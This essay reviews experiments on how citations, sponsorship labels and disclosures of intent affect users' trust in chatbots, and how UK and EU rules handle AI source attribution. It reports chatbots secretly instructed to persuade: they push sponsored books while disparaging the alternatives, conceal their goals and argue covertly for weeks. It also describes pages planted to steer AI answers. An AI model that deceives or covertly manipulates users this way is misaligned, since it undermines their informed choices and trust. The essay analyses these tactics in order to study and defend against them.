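In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they held the cursor over a number. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the answer's text, while others got random citations from other people's questions. The software added both kinds after ChatGPT had written the answer, so none of them showed where the answer came from.

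Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education, politics and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. The 0.13 rise could also easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, although the paper's abstract says that citations increased trust even when they were random.

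*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each one was. The wording was the same for everyone, but 785 people saw clickable links beside the answers, 814 saw plain text, and the rest saw other designs. Links raised the average rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

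Both effects are small, at about 4% of the scale's range in the first experiment and 1.5% in the second. More trust is not bad in itself, because most of the answers were probably right.

At least one of the answers in Li and Aral's study was wrong, and its source could have revealed this. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google's system included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes and increasing government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly increased trust.

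### Relevant links and bad ones

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether the quality of the links matters. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Li and Aral found that bad links made no detectable difference. But their participants saw very different things:

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
|---|---|---|
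| Visible beside the answer | Numbers in brackets | Clickable links |
| Bad citations | Every address unrelated to the answer | One link broken or irrelevant, the rest unchanged |
| Who saw them | Different people from those who saw relevant citations | The same people, on three of seven answers |
| Change in trust compared with good citations | −0.27 on a 10-point scale | −0.02 on a 7-point scale |

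Most people who had links in Li and Aral's experiment probably never opened the bad one, because they made only about one extra click for every three answers. The result is also much more certain for broken links, which replaced good ones in five answers, than for irrelevant links, which replaced them in two. For irrelevant links, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole 0.09-point benefit of having links without the experiment detecting it.

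In the other experiment, it is unclear why random citations reduced trust. Participants held the cursor over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and random and relevant citations looked identical unless they did. When participants checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, roughly 0.7 points below the average for answers with relevant citations. Because they checked only about a tenth of the answers, this lowers the overall average by 0.07, which is only about a quarter of the gap.

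Chance may explain much of the remainder. Each participant saw only one kind of citation and rated ten answers, and a person who rates one answer generously tends to rate the others generously too. But Ding and colleagues' published analysis code treats each rating as if it came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Li and Aral's main analysis has the same weakness, but they ran a check that deals with it. They randomly reshuffled participants between the groups 500 times and counted how often this produced an effect as large as the real one. The effect of links on trust remained statistically significant (p = 0.03), though the check implies a margin of error about twice as wide as the original. If the margins in the smaller experiment also doubled, the benefit of citations would be barely significant (p ≈ 0.04) and the penalty for random citations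 would no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.14). The two experiments may therefore not really disagree.

### Checking and distrust

Of the 197 people who saw citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one. The rate was 25% among people who saw one citation per answer and 58% among those who saw five. Some of that difference may come from accidental hovering, since a cursor is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single one.

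People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. On this view, distrust leads people to check. But the experiment did not assign anyone to check, so this is only a correlation. Seeing an irrelevant address could instead have lowered trust, or a vague answer could have caused both the checking and the low rating.

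Checking a random citation, which had nothing to do with the answer, did not detectably lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers. Few people checked one, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers who discover an irrelevant citation may treat it as an isolated mistake.

Lower trust does not necessarily lead to more checking either. Another group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers with orange highlighting on statements that other web pages contradicted. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, but people who saw it spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text, while people who saw links spent about six seconds more. The people who saw highlighting may have relied on the colours instead of reading carefully.

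### Source labels that nobody could open

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person studied a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot gave right or wrong information about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons below the answer, others showed the chatbot's confidence as a label or percentage, and some had neither. Participants could not open the sources, so any effect of the icons had to come from seeing them.

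That effect was small. People trusted the chatbot more with source icons than with a confidence percentage, but not detectably more than with no label. Only about 520 people saw the icons alone and a similar number saw no label, which is too few to detect an effect the size of Li and Aral's, so the two results are compatible.

Participants also struggled to recognise errors. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63 on a five-point scale for accuracy. One wrong answer put the drug's maximum daily dose at 7,400 mg, about three times the figure in the right answer.

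Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. The differences between the labels disappeared, while the difference between right and wrong answers became very large. This is to be expected, because a source icon adds nothing once people know that an answer is wrong. The ratings from before the announcement are the relevant ones for manipulation, since someone reading a manipulated answer usually has nobody to tell them that it is wrong. The later ratings therefore don't show that source labels are harmless.

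### Accepting wrong answers

*Over-reliance* means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured it by giving 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta and then gave their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

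| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot test, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Some participants would have made the same mistakes without an assistant.

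Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links on their own increased agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10.

People clicked a link on only 22–28% of the answers that had them, but those clicks may explain the whole benefit. If people who did not click accepted 78.2% of wrong answers, the same rate as without links, people who clicked would have had to accept about 42% to produce the overall rate of 68.2%, which is plausible. Warren and colleagues, summarising the study, say that checking sources helped people judge when to rely on the answer but did not eliminate over-reliance.

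The same links that helped people detect errors also falsely reassured them. On a seven-point scale, people's rating of how well Theta had justified a wrong answer rose from 2.8 without links to 3.9 with them, although the linked pages generally contained accurate information. People also became more confident in their final answers, even though only 32% of those answers were right.

The last two rows of the table are the most realistic for most purposes, because assistants rarely answer without explaining. When Theta explained its answer, adding links reduced over-reliance by only 6 points, to 76.9%, about the same rate as when people got neither an explanation nor links.

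Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those with consistent explanations or none. This result comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways, and a careful manipulator would avoid contradictions.

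### Full articles, passages and explanations

Readers who follow a link must find the relevant part of the page themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested whether doing some of this searching for people helps them find errors. They had 162 people judge 15 AI-generated statements about three articles on wildlife conservation. The statements covered details such as a study's location and main finding, and about 30% were wrong. For example, one gave Canada as the location of a study done in Scotland.

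Participants could check each statement against either the full article, the three passages that best matched the statement's wording, or an explanation written by a language model. People given passages or explanations could not open the full article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right statements rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
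| All statements judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's statements (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The first two rows are calculations from the published averages, and they assume that exactly 30% of the statements in each group were wrong. If *w* is the share of all judgements in which someone accepted a wrong statement, then

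accuracy − acceptance rate = 0.3 − 2*w*

For explanations, accuracy was 0.808 and people accepted 86.5% of statements. This means that 17.9% of all statements were wrong but accepted (*w* = 0.179). Since 30% of all statements were wrong, people accepted about 60% of the wrong ones (0.179 / 0.3) and caught the other 40%.

People with explanations missed far more errors but also rejected fewer correct statements. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the problem barely shows in overall accuracy, which differed by only 5 points between the groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with explanations were as confident in their judgements as everyone else, so they were unaware of missing more errors.

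Passages offered the best compromise. People worked about 28% faster than with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more correct statements. The passages may have left out what people needed to confirm a statement that drew on several parts of the article. In everyday use, where most answers are correct, these false alarms could greatly outnumber the errors caught.

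Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. This put the explanations at an unfair disadvantage as a tool for checking. The model sometimes pointed out the error anyway, but it might have done so more often with neutral instructions.

This flaw makes the experiment more relevant to manipulation, because a sponsor who pays for a hidden instruction to recommend a pill is also asking a model to justify an answer chosen in advance. Participants who thought they were reading an independent check missed most of the errors, and they trusted the AI more than participants who could read the article did.

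All three displays would probably do worse outside the laboratory. The researchers excluded results from people who did not open the material, and every participant knew their job was to look for mistakes.

### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) placed evidence next to the AI's output instead of linking to it. They showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, people chose to use the verdict or do more research. Each claim came with two documents, which people could open in the same window by clicking a box.

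Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked a link on only 22–28% of answers, and records of ordinary browsing also show far lower rates. People plausibly read more when they do not have to leave the page, but the tasks were different, so the position of the evidence may not explain the whole gap.

Reading the evidence did not prevent over-reliance. Participants used wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time and right verdicts 73.4% of the time. Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without them. Participants also chose to do more research for 27% of the right verdicts, so that choice doesn't mean they had found an error.

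The experiment also varied whether people saw a written explanation. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and others saw only the verdict and a percentage for certainty. Of the people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with only 55–57% of those who saw one. People evidently read the explanations in place of some of the documents.

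Yet explanations did not detectably make participants more likely to use wrong verdicts. The rates were 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with explanations missed many more errors. One likely reason for the difference is that they had nothing else to check, whereas participants in this study could compare the explanation with the evidence. Some said that reading the two together helped them spot faults in the AI's logic. An assistant that summarises its sources may therefore do less harm if it shows the original passages directly below the summary.

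Warren and colleagues hid the documents' sources from participants and told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants disliked this and tried to guess the sources from the documents' format and language. Several treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A fake clinic could exploit this by filling its review with precise, invented percentages.

### Sources that match the reader's politics

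Naming a source gives readers more information for judging a claim, but it also lets a manipulator choose a source those readers already like. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 people in the US a piece of partisan misinformation, then an AI-generated verdict on it. The verdict cited a source from the reader's own political side, the opposing side or a third party. Citing the reader's own side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured that side.

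This makes sense as a response to evidence, since a conservative newspaper has little reason to debunk a false story that helps conservatives. An honest assistant could use the finding to correct people's beliefs more effectively. But an assistant could also search for a source that the user's side trusts and cite it to support a false claim. Zhu and colleagues tested only corrections of misinformation, so their experiment does not show whether the tactic also works for spreading it.

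### Getting people to check

The evidence for prompting people to check sources is weaker than the evidence for showing them passages. None of these experiments prompted only some participants and then compared how many errors each group caught. *When Should I Trust This?* came closest, with one version of its screenshots showing a chatbot that advised people to confirm its instructions with a gardening resource. Participants could not act on this advice, and Warren and colleagues measured only their opinions of the chatbot.

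How an interface words its question may matter more than a general reminder. When Warren and colleagues first tried out the task for *Show me the evidence*, they asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. After three sessions, they found that people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. They wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they changed the question to whether people would use the AI's prediction and added a five-minute limit. The original version might be better as a safeguard against manipulation.

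Three sessions can only suggest an idea for a proper test. A related technique, cognitive forcing, makes people give their own answer before they see the system's. An assistant could similarly show the key passages before its recommendation when a question is important. Many users would find this annoying, however, because they use an assistant to avoid reading the sources.

The effect of any prompt might also fade quickly. In Li and Aral's experiment, people shown links spent longer than the other groups on the first three answers, but the difference later shrank. Ding and colleagues expected a similar decline in checking over their ten questions but did not find one. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what people do after months of using the same assistant.

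### Noticing a manipulated source

None of these experiments tested whether people notice when a source has been manipulated. Li and Aral came closest by using broken and irrelevant links, but a link to a planted page works, and the page is on topic.

The experiments on error detection probably overstate how well people would do against planted pages. Kim and colleagues' links led to real, generally accurate pages, and the article in Irons and colleagues' task was always right. A wrong answer therefore conflicted with its source, or at least lacked support, and people could catch it by comparing the two. An answer based on the fake clinic review would match its source, so the same comparison wouldn't reveal the error, and showing the review's text with the answer would make the match easier to see.

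A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take a report like the one that recommended Sol Azteca, the fictitious restaurant, and randomly assign people to see it with no sources, with a link to the altered forum page, or with the planted passage itself. They would then ask which restaurants people would visit. Including the real restaurants would show whether people became better at rejecting the fake one or just more suspicious of all of them. People should also be free to ignore the sources, because disclosure fails mainly when they do, and telling them to look for errors would hide this.

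Such a trial might need to be very large. Suppose 20% of people reject the planted recommendation when they see no sources. Researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 25%. But disclosure protects only six readers in 1,000 under the invented figures used earlier to illustrate its steps. Detecting that increase, from 20% to 20.6%, would take about 70,000 people per group, which is realistic only for a company that can run the test on its own users.

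## Experiments on disclosing sponsorship and persuasive intent

Some experiments measure manipulation directly by giving a chatbot a hidden goal and recording how often people go along with it. They disclose a sponsor, an instruction or a sensor rather than the pages an assistant retrieved, so they do not test source disclosure. They do show whether people who learn about an influence recognise it as a problem and resist it, which are the last two steps that source disclosure depends on.

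### Choosing a sponsored book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, and others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

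| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

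The warning told participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and the interface labelled each sponsored book. Participants who saw the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. Persuasion raised the share choosing sponsored books above the 20% baseline by 41.2 points without labels and 35.5 points with them, so the labels removed about 14% of the effect. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the labels could have removed as much as 37% of the effect or slightly increased it. The researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so they did not randomly assign participants between the two.

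The instruction to avoid notice had a much bigger effect than the labels. It cut the added share from 41.2 points to 20.7, partly because the model had to describe the other books more fully. A seller who needs to avoid suspicion may therefore lose about half of the benefit, which is a reason to make detection more likely even if most people still miss the manipulation.

The model's tactics may help explain why labels did so little. When it wasn't instructed to be subtle, it wrote roughly 67 more words about sponsored books than about others, and often added warnings to its descriptions of the others. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model disparaged the alternatives or described them flatly. The model chose its own tactics, so this is only a correlation. But if disparaging the alternatives works, a label on the sponsored book is in the wrong place, because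 it warns readers only about the praise for that book, not about the faint praise for the other four.

### How the detection score works

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books that the system seemed to favour. Their score was the percentage of those books that really were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The average is therefore roughly the share of people who noticed something multiplied by how accurate they were:

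- without labels: 22.3% × 80.1% = 17.9%
- with labels: 39.9% × 87.3% = 34.8%
- with concealment: 14.6% × 68.0% = 9.9%

(The last two differ slightly from the published scores because Salvi and colleagues averaged across the five models.)

Most people scored zero because they noticed nothing, while those who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. Some people also report bias on little evidence. When the chatbot did nothing more than list sponsored books first, 10.7% said they had noticed bias, and only 37.6% of the books they named were sponsored. In the concealed version, 14.6% noticed something, which is not reliably higher than 10.7%.

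Although the labels identified every sponsored book, the score with labels was only 35.1%. This probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored, because the survey asked about "bias" rather than whether they had seen the labels, and people may not think of openly labelled advertising as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Two years earlier, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) had warned that users might not find sponsored icons in a chatbot useful or informative.

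Unlabelled advertising is hard to spot in other settings too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarises a study in which 179 people often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers that did not disclose the ads.

### Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, or what it is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been persuasive. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. Participants rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. They fell into three groups:

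1. One group saw no disclosure.
2. Another saw a card stating that their conversation partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. This follows the logic of Article 50 of the EU AI Act.
3. The last group saw the same card with more information. It named the position that the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal, and described its method. The banner added that the chatbot's instructions were to change their opinion.

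Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting views, the AI label changed the rise by less than 0.1 points, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2).

People who saw the intent disclosure did not leave the conversation sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure. At least once, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.1% of the group with no disclosure. They also reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads. About 79% later remembered the disclosure. If the disclosure worked only on those people, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points, leaving a third of the original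 effect.

The survey platform made this disclosure, not the chatbot, which was not told which group a participant was in and kept trying to hide its goal. The researchers could disclose the instructions accurately because they had written them and wanted some participants to see them. Outside an experiment, the operator who writes a hidden instruction often controls the interface as well, and has a strong incentive to omit the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that such a disclosure depends on what the operator reports, and argue that it should be binding and open to audit.

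The experiment also does not show whether the disclosure made people better judges of the chatbot's claims. They may have discounted everything it said, including accurate evidence for a good policy. Some may have changed their minds but been reluctant to admit it because they had just read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

### Why one disclosure worked better than the other

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a brief warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced a persuasive chatbot's effect on political beliefs by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans.

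| What people learned | Experiment | Reduction in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| The chatbot promotes some books, and which ones are sponsored | Salvi and colleagues | About 14%, not statistically significant |
| Language models can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 48% |
| This chatbot's goal, method and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half |

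The successful disclosures probably worked because they gave people new and relevant information. The AI label gave almost no one new information, because 98% of people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. The sponsorship labels showed which books had a sponsor, but not that the model had instructions to argue for those books as persuasively as it could.

The follow-up to the book experiment fits this explanation. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking $1, then chose again after the researchers revealed the manipulation. The share who kept the book fell by 5.2 points without labels and by 5.0 points with them. If the labels had already made the manipulation clear, learning about it afterwards should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group. However, the margin of error on each figure is about 2.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate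 difference.

Timing does not explain the difference, because both experiments informed people before the conversation and reminded them during it. Attention might explain some of the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their card on the screen for at least ten seconds, but there is no comparable evidence that the book buyers read their warning.

Quoting the chatbot's actual instructions does not seem necessary either, since the general warning worked about as well. A school or a browser could therefore give such a warning without knowing anything about a particular chatbot or relying on its operator to be honest. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI overall. It might still lead them to reject good arguments from an honest assistant, and people who saw it every day might stop noticing it.

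Another possibility is that the bookselling chatbot undermined its own disclosure. Unlike the political chatbot, it had information about the labels, and it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But its other tactics hardly changed, so this probably had little effect.

The difference between shopping and politics is harder to rule out, because both disclosures that worked concerned political opinions. Someone who wants a good novel may not care that it is sponsored, especially when the whole catalogue comes from lists of readers' favourites. Shoppers also rely on the chatbot to describe books they have never heard of, whereas people often have their own reasons for a political view. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some customers the bookselling chatbot's instructions and others only the labels. If seeing the instructions halved the chatbot's effect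 too, the type of decision would matter less than what people learned from the disclosure.

The effects of the two disclosures may also differ less than they appear to. The labels could have removed as much as 37% of the chatbot's effect, and the interval for the intent disclosure starts at about 35%. The book experiment does not show that sponsorship labels never work.

### Disclosing a hidden sensor

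A chatbot can also draw on information that users do not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each wear a virtual reality headset for four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to adapt its arguments to their apparent state. After the second conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could use these measurements.

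Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements, but afterwards the difference was only 0.33 points. The disclosure always came halfway through, because people cannot forget what they have learned, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the later ratings. The ratings fell suddenly after the disclosure rather than gradually, which suggests that it had some effect, but four conversations are too few to be sure.

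The chatbot moved people's opinions about 0.57 points further when it had the measurements, and the study found no clear sign that this advantage shrank after the disclosure. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a change. Still, a disclosure might make people think less of a chatbot without making them much harder to persuade.

One participant who knew about the sensor said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." A list of retrieved pages has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how the pages affected the answer. Wei and colleagues recommend showing users when a chatbot is using their measurements, letting them turn this off, and keeping a log that auditors can check.

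### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments began with a persuasive conversation. In everyday use, a chatbot with a hidden political goal can pursue it only when a conversation offers an opening. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue briefly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version for the same period, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

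The covert version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly income. The covert effect was smaller partly because 40% of the people with the covert version never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

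Users hardly noticed the covert persuasion. It raised their ratings of how much the assistant was "trying to persuade" them by 0.13 standard deviations, while the open conversation raised the equivalent rating by 1.55. They were also slightly less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend, so covert persuasion may hurt the provider's business even when few users can say what is wrong.

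These results are reassuring about political persuasion, but less so about shopping or health. A person who asks for a book, or for help with tiredness, gives the chatbot an immediate chance to influence their choice. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its intentions still doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book from the 20% expected by chance. Velez and colleagues also note that steering an assistant through biased sources could have larger effects than those they measured.

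The study's assistant displayed source links beside claims from its web searches, but the links could not reveal the hidden instruction. Every group had the same links, so the study cannot show whether they helped people resist.

Comparing many answers would be a better way to find such an instruction. The covert assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing the topic raised at least once. The auditor would also need to compare them with conversations held with an assistant without the instruction, because any assistant might mention basic income occasionally.

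### Applying the results to sources

A link to a source resembles a sponsorship label more than a disclosure of intent. If an assistant recommends a pill and links to the manufacturer's website, the reader learns who benefits but not whether the assistant has instructions to promote the pill. In the book experiment, most people accepted the chatbot's recommendation even when they had this kind of information. Readers may be more sceptical about a pill than about a novel, and a link to the manufacturer also shows that the evidence comes from an interested party. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that showing an obvious commercial source is a sufficient safeguard.

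Planted sources are harder to disclose because the assistant's developer does not know the truth either. The survey platform could announce the chatbot's goal because it had the instructions. A developer whose assistant retrieves the fake clinic review has only a page that looks like an honest review, and the manufacturer will not correct it. A sponsor's hidden instruction is easier to disclose because it passes through the system of the company that runs the model, which could in principle show it to users even if the operator would prefer not to.

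The successful disclosures also reached people without any effort on their part. Suppose that the same statement of intent had been behind a link that 5% of readers opened, and that it had reduced persuasion by 8.6 points for each of them. The average reduction would have been

0.05 × 8.6 = 0.43 points

compared with 6.8 points in the experiment. Information that works well on a card may therefore do almost nothing when readers have to click to find it.

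An assistant could warn users, beside its recommendations, that companies sometimes publish pages designed to influence AI answers. This general warning wouldn't require the assistant to know which page is planted or the user to click anything. The evidence from politics suggests that it might help, but it might also make people distrust honest pages. Researchers could test this by adding a group that sees the warning to the fictitious-restaurant trial proposed earlier.

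## What laws and developer rules require assistants to show

The European Union requires chatbots to tell people they are AI systems, and the UK requires Google to credit the websites behind its AI search answers. OpenAI and Anthropic require developers who use their search tools to display citations. None of these rules requires an assistant to show which sources changed its answer, although the UK's competition regulator proposed a similar requirement but dropped it.

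### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose trial found that an AI label did not detectably reduce persuasion. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two other duties. Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

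These duties all concern whether a machine produced something, so they do not cover retrieved sources. An assistant that recommends a pill because of a fake clinic review can meet the first duty by saying it is an AI. In July 2026 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they are non-binding but meant to shape how national market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50. Such guidelines interpret the article and cannot add a duty to list retrieved pages.

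### Sponsors and targeting in political advertising

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a different EU law as a model, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which covers political advertisements but not chatbots. It requires these advertisements to be labeled as political and to name their sponsors. If an advertiser used personal data to choose who would see an advertisement, those people must also be told the main parameters and the logic behind the choice.

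Applied to an assistant, the first rule would reveal who paid for a hidden instruction to recommend a pill. The second rule concerns the choice of audience, so it has no exact equivalent for assistants, but a similar rule could cover the choice of evidence. If a health assistant excluded sites reporting a drug's failed trials, its operator would have to disclose that. Neither rule would help with a planted page, because the manufacturer behind it pays the operator nothing, so the operator has no sponsor to name.

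### The UK's rule for Google's AI answers

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, has imposed the rule closest to source disclosure. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* set out the rule on 3 June 2026. The rule came into force on 3 December and runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it. Its main purpose is to protect publishers, who can now keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without leaving its ordinary search results.

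The attribution clause covers AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's conversational search) for users in the UK. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute web content clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach it. The clause does not cover the Gemini assistant, so a user could get the same recommendation from AI Mode and Gemini but have this protection only in AI Mode.

The notice does not define "accurately". In *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, the CMA expects attribution to help people check whether an answer is true and understand which sources informed it. The first aim requires citing sources that support the answer, and the second requires citing sources that influenced it, but the clause mentions neither requirement.

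It also tells Google to consider user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity. To increase diversity, Google could link to a page that had no effect on the answer instead of one that did. In May 2026, Google's *AI features and your website* said that its models identify "more supporting web pages" while generating a response, which lets Google show more diverse links. The word "supporting" suggests that these pages agree with the answer, not that they shaped it.

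### The contribution test that the CMA dropped

The CMA's January 2026 draft came much closer to requiring disclosure of what influenced a response. It expected Google to give users access to any content that made a "significant contribution" to the response.

Google objected that this would be hard to determine and could force it to show "dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources". If someone asked for the population of London, it said, the system might retrieve pages about London in Canada as well as London in the UK, then disregard the Canadian ones. Google argued that those pages would still have "contributed" to the response. The CMA removed the phrase, citing its ambiguity and the technical difficulty of identifying which sources qualify.

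The London example is a good argument against listing everything a system retrieves, but a weak one against disclosing what influenced its answer. If removing the Canadian pages would not change the answer, they did not influence it, and Google would not have to show them.

Google's point about the difficulty of measuring influence is stronger, because the methods disagree and some miss duplicated pages. However, Google had told the CMA that it trains the models behind these features to follow closely the snippets and links that a search returns. If they do, the retrieved pages clearly influence the answer as a group, and the hard part is determining how much each page contributed. A regulator could address that by choosing one definition of influence and testing it on a sample of answers.

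### How the CMA checks compliance

The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to report on its own compliance. An officer whom Google appoints must explain how far the company has complied and provide enough data and internal documents for the CMA to verify this. The first report is due on 3 January 2027, the second six months later, and the rest annually. Google must describe any audits it has carried out, but the notice does not require it to carry out any.

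Google's reporting duties are weaker for attribution than for the controls that let publishers withhold their pages. Google must provide data on the use of the controls and explain how it makes sure they work, for example through adversarial testing. For attribution, it must describe its approach and any changes, and supply copies of its public explanations. The notice does not specifically require Google to report how often its attributions are wrong, but the CMA can use its formal powers to demand that evidence.

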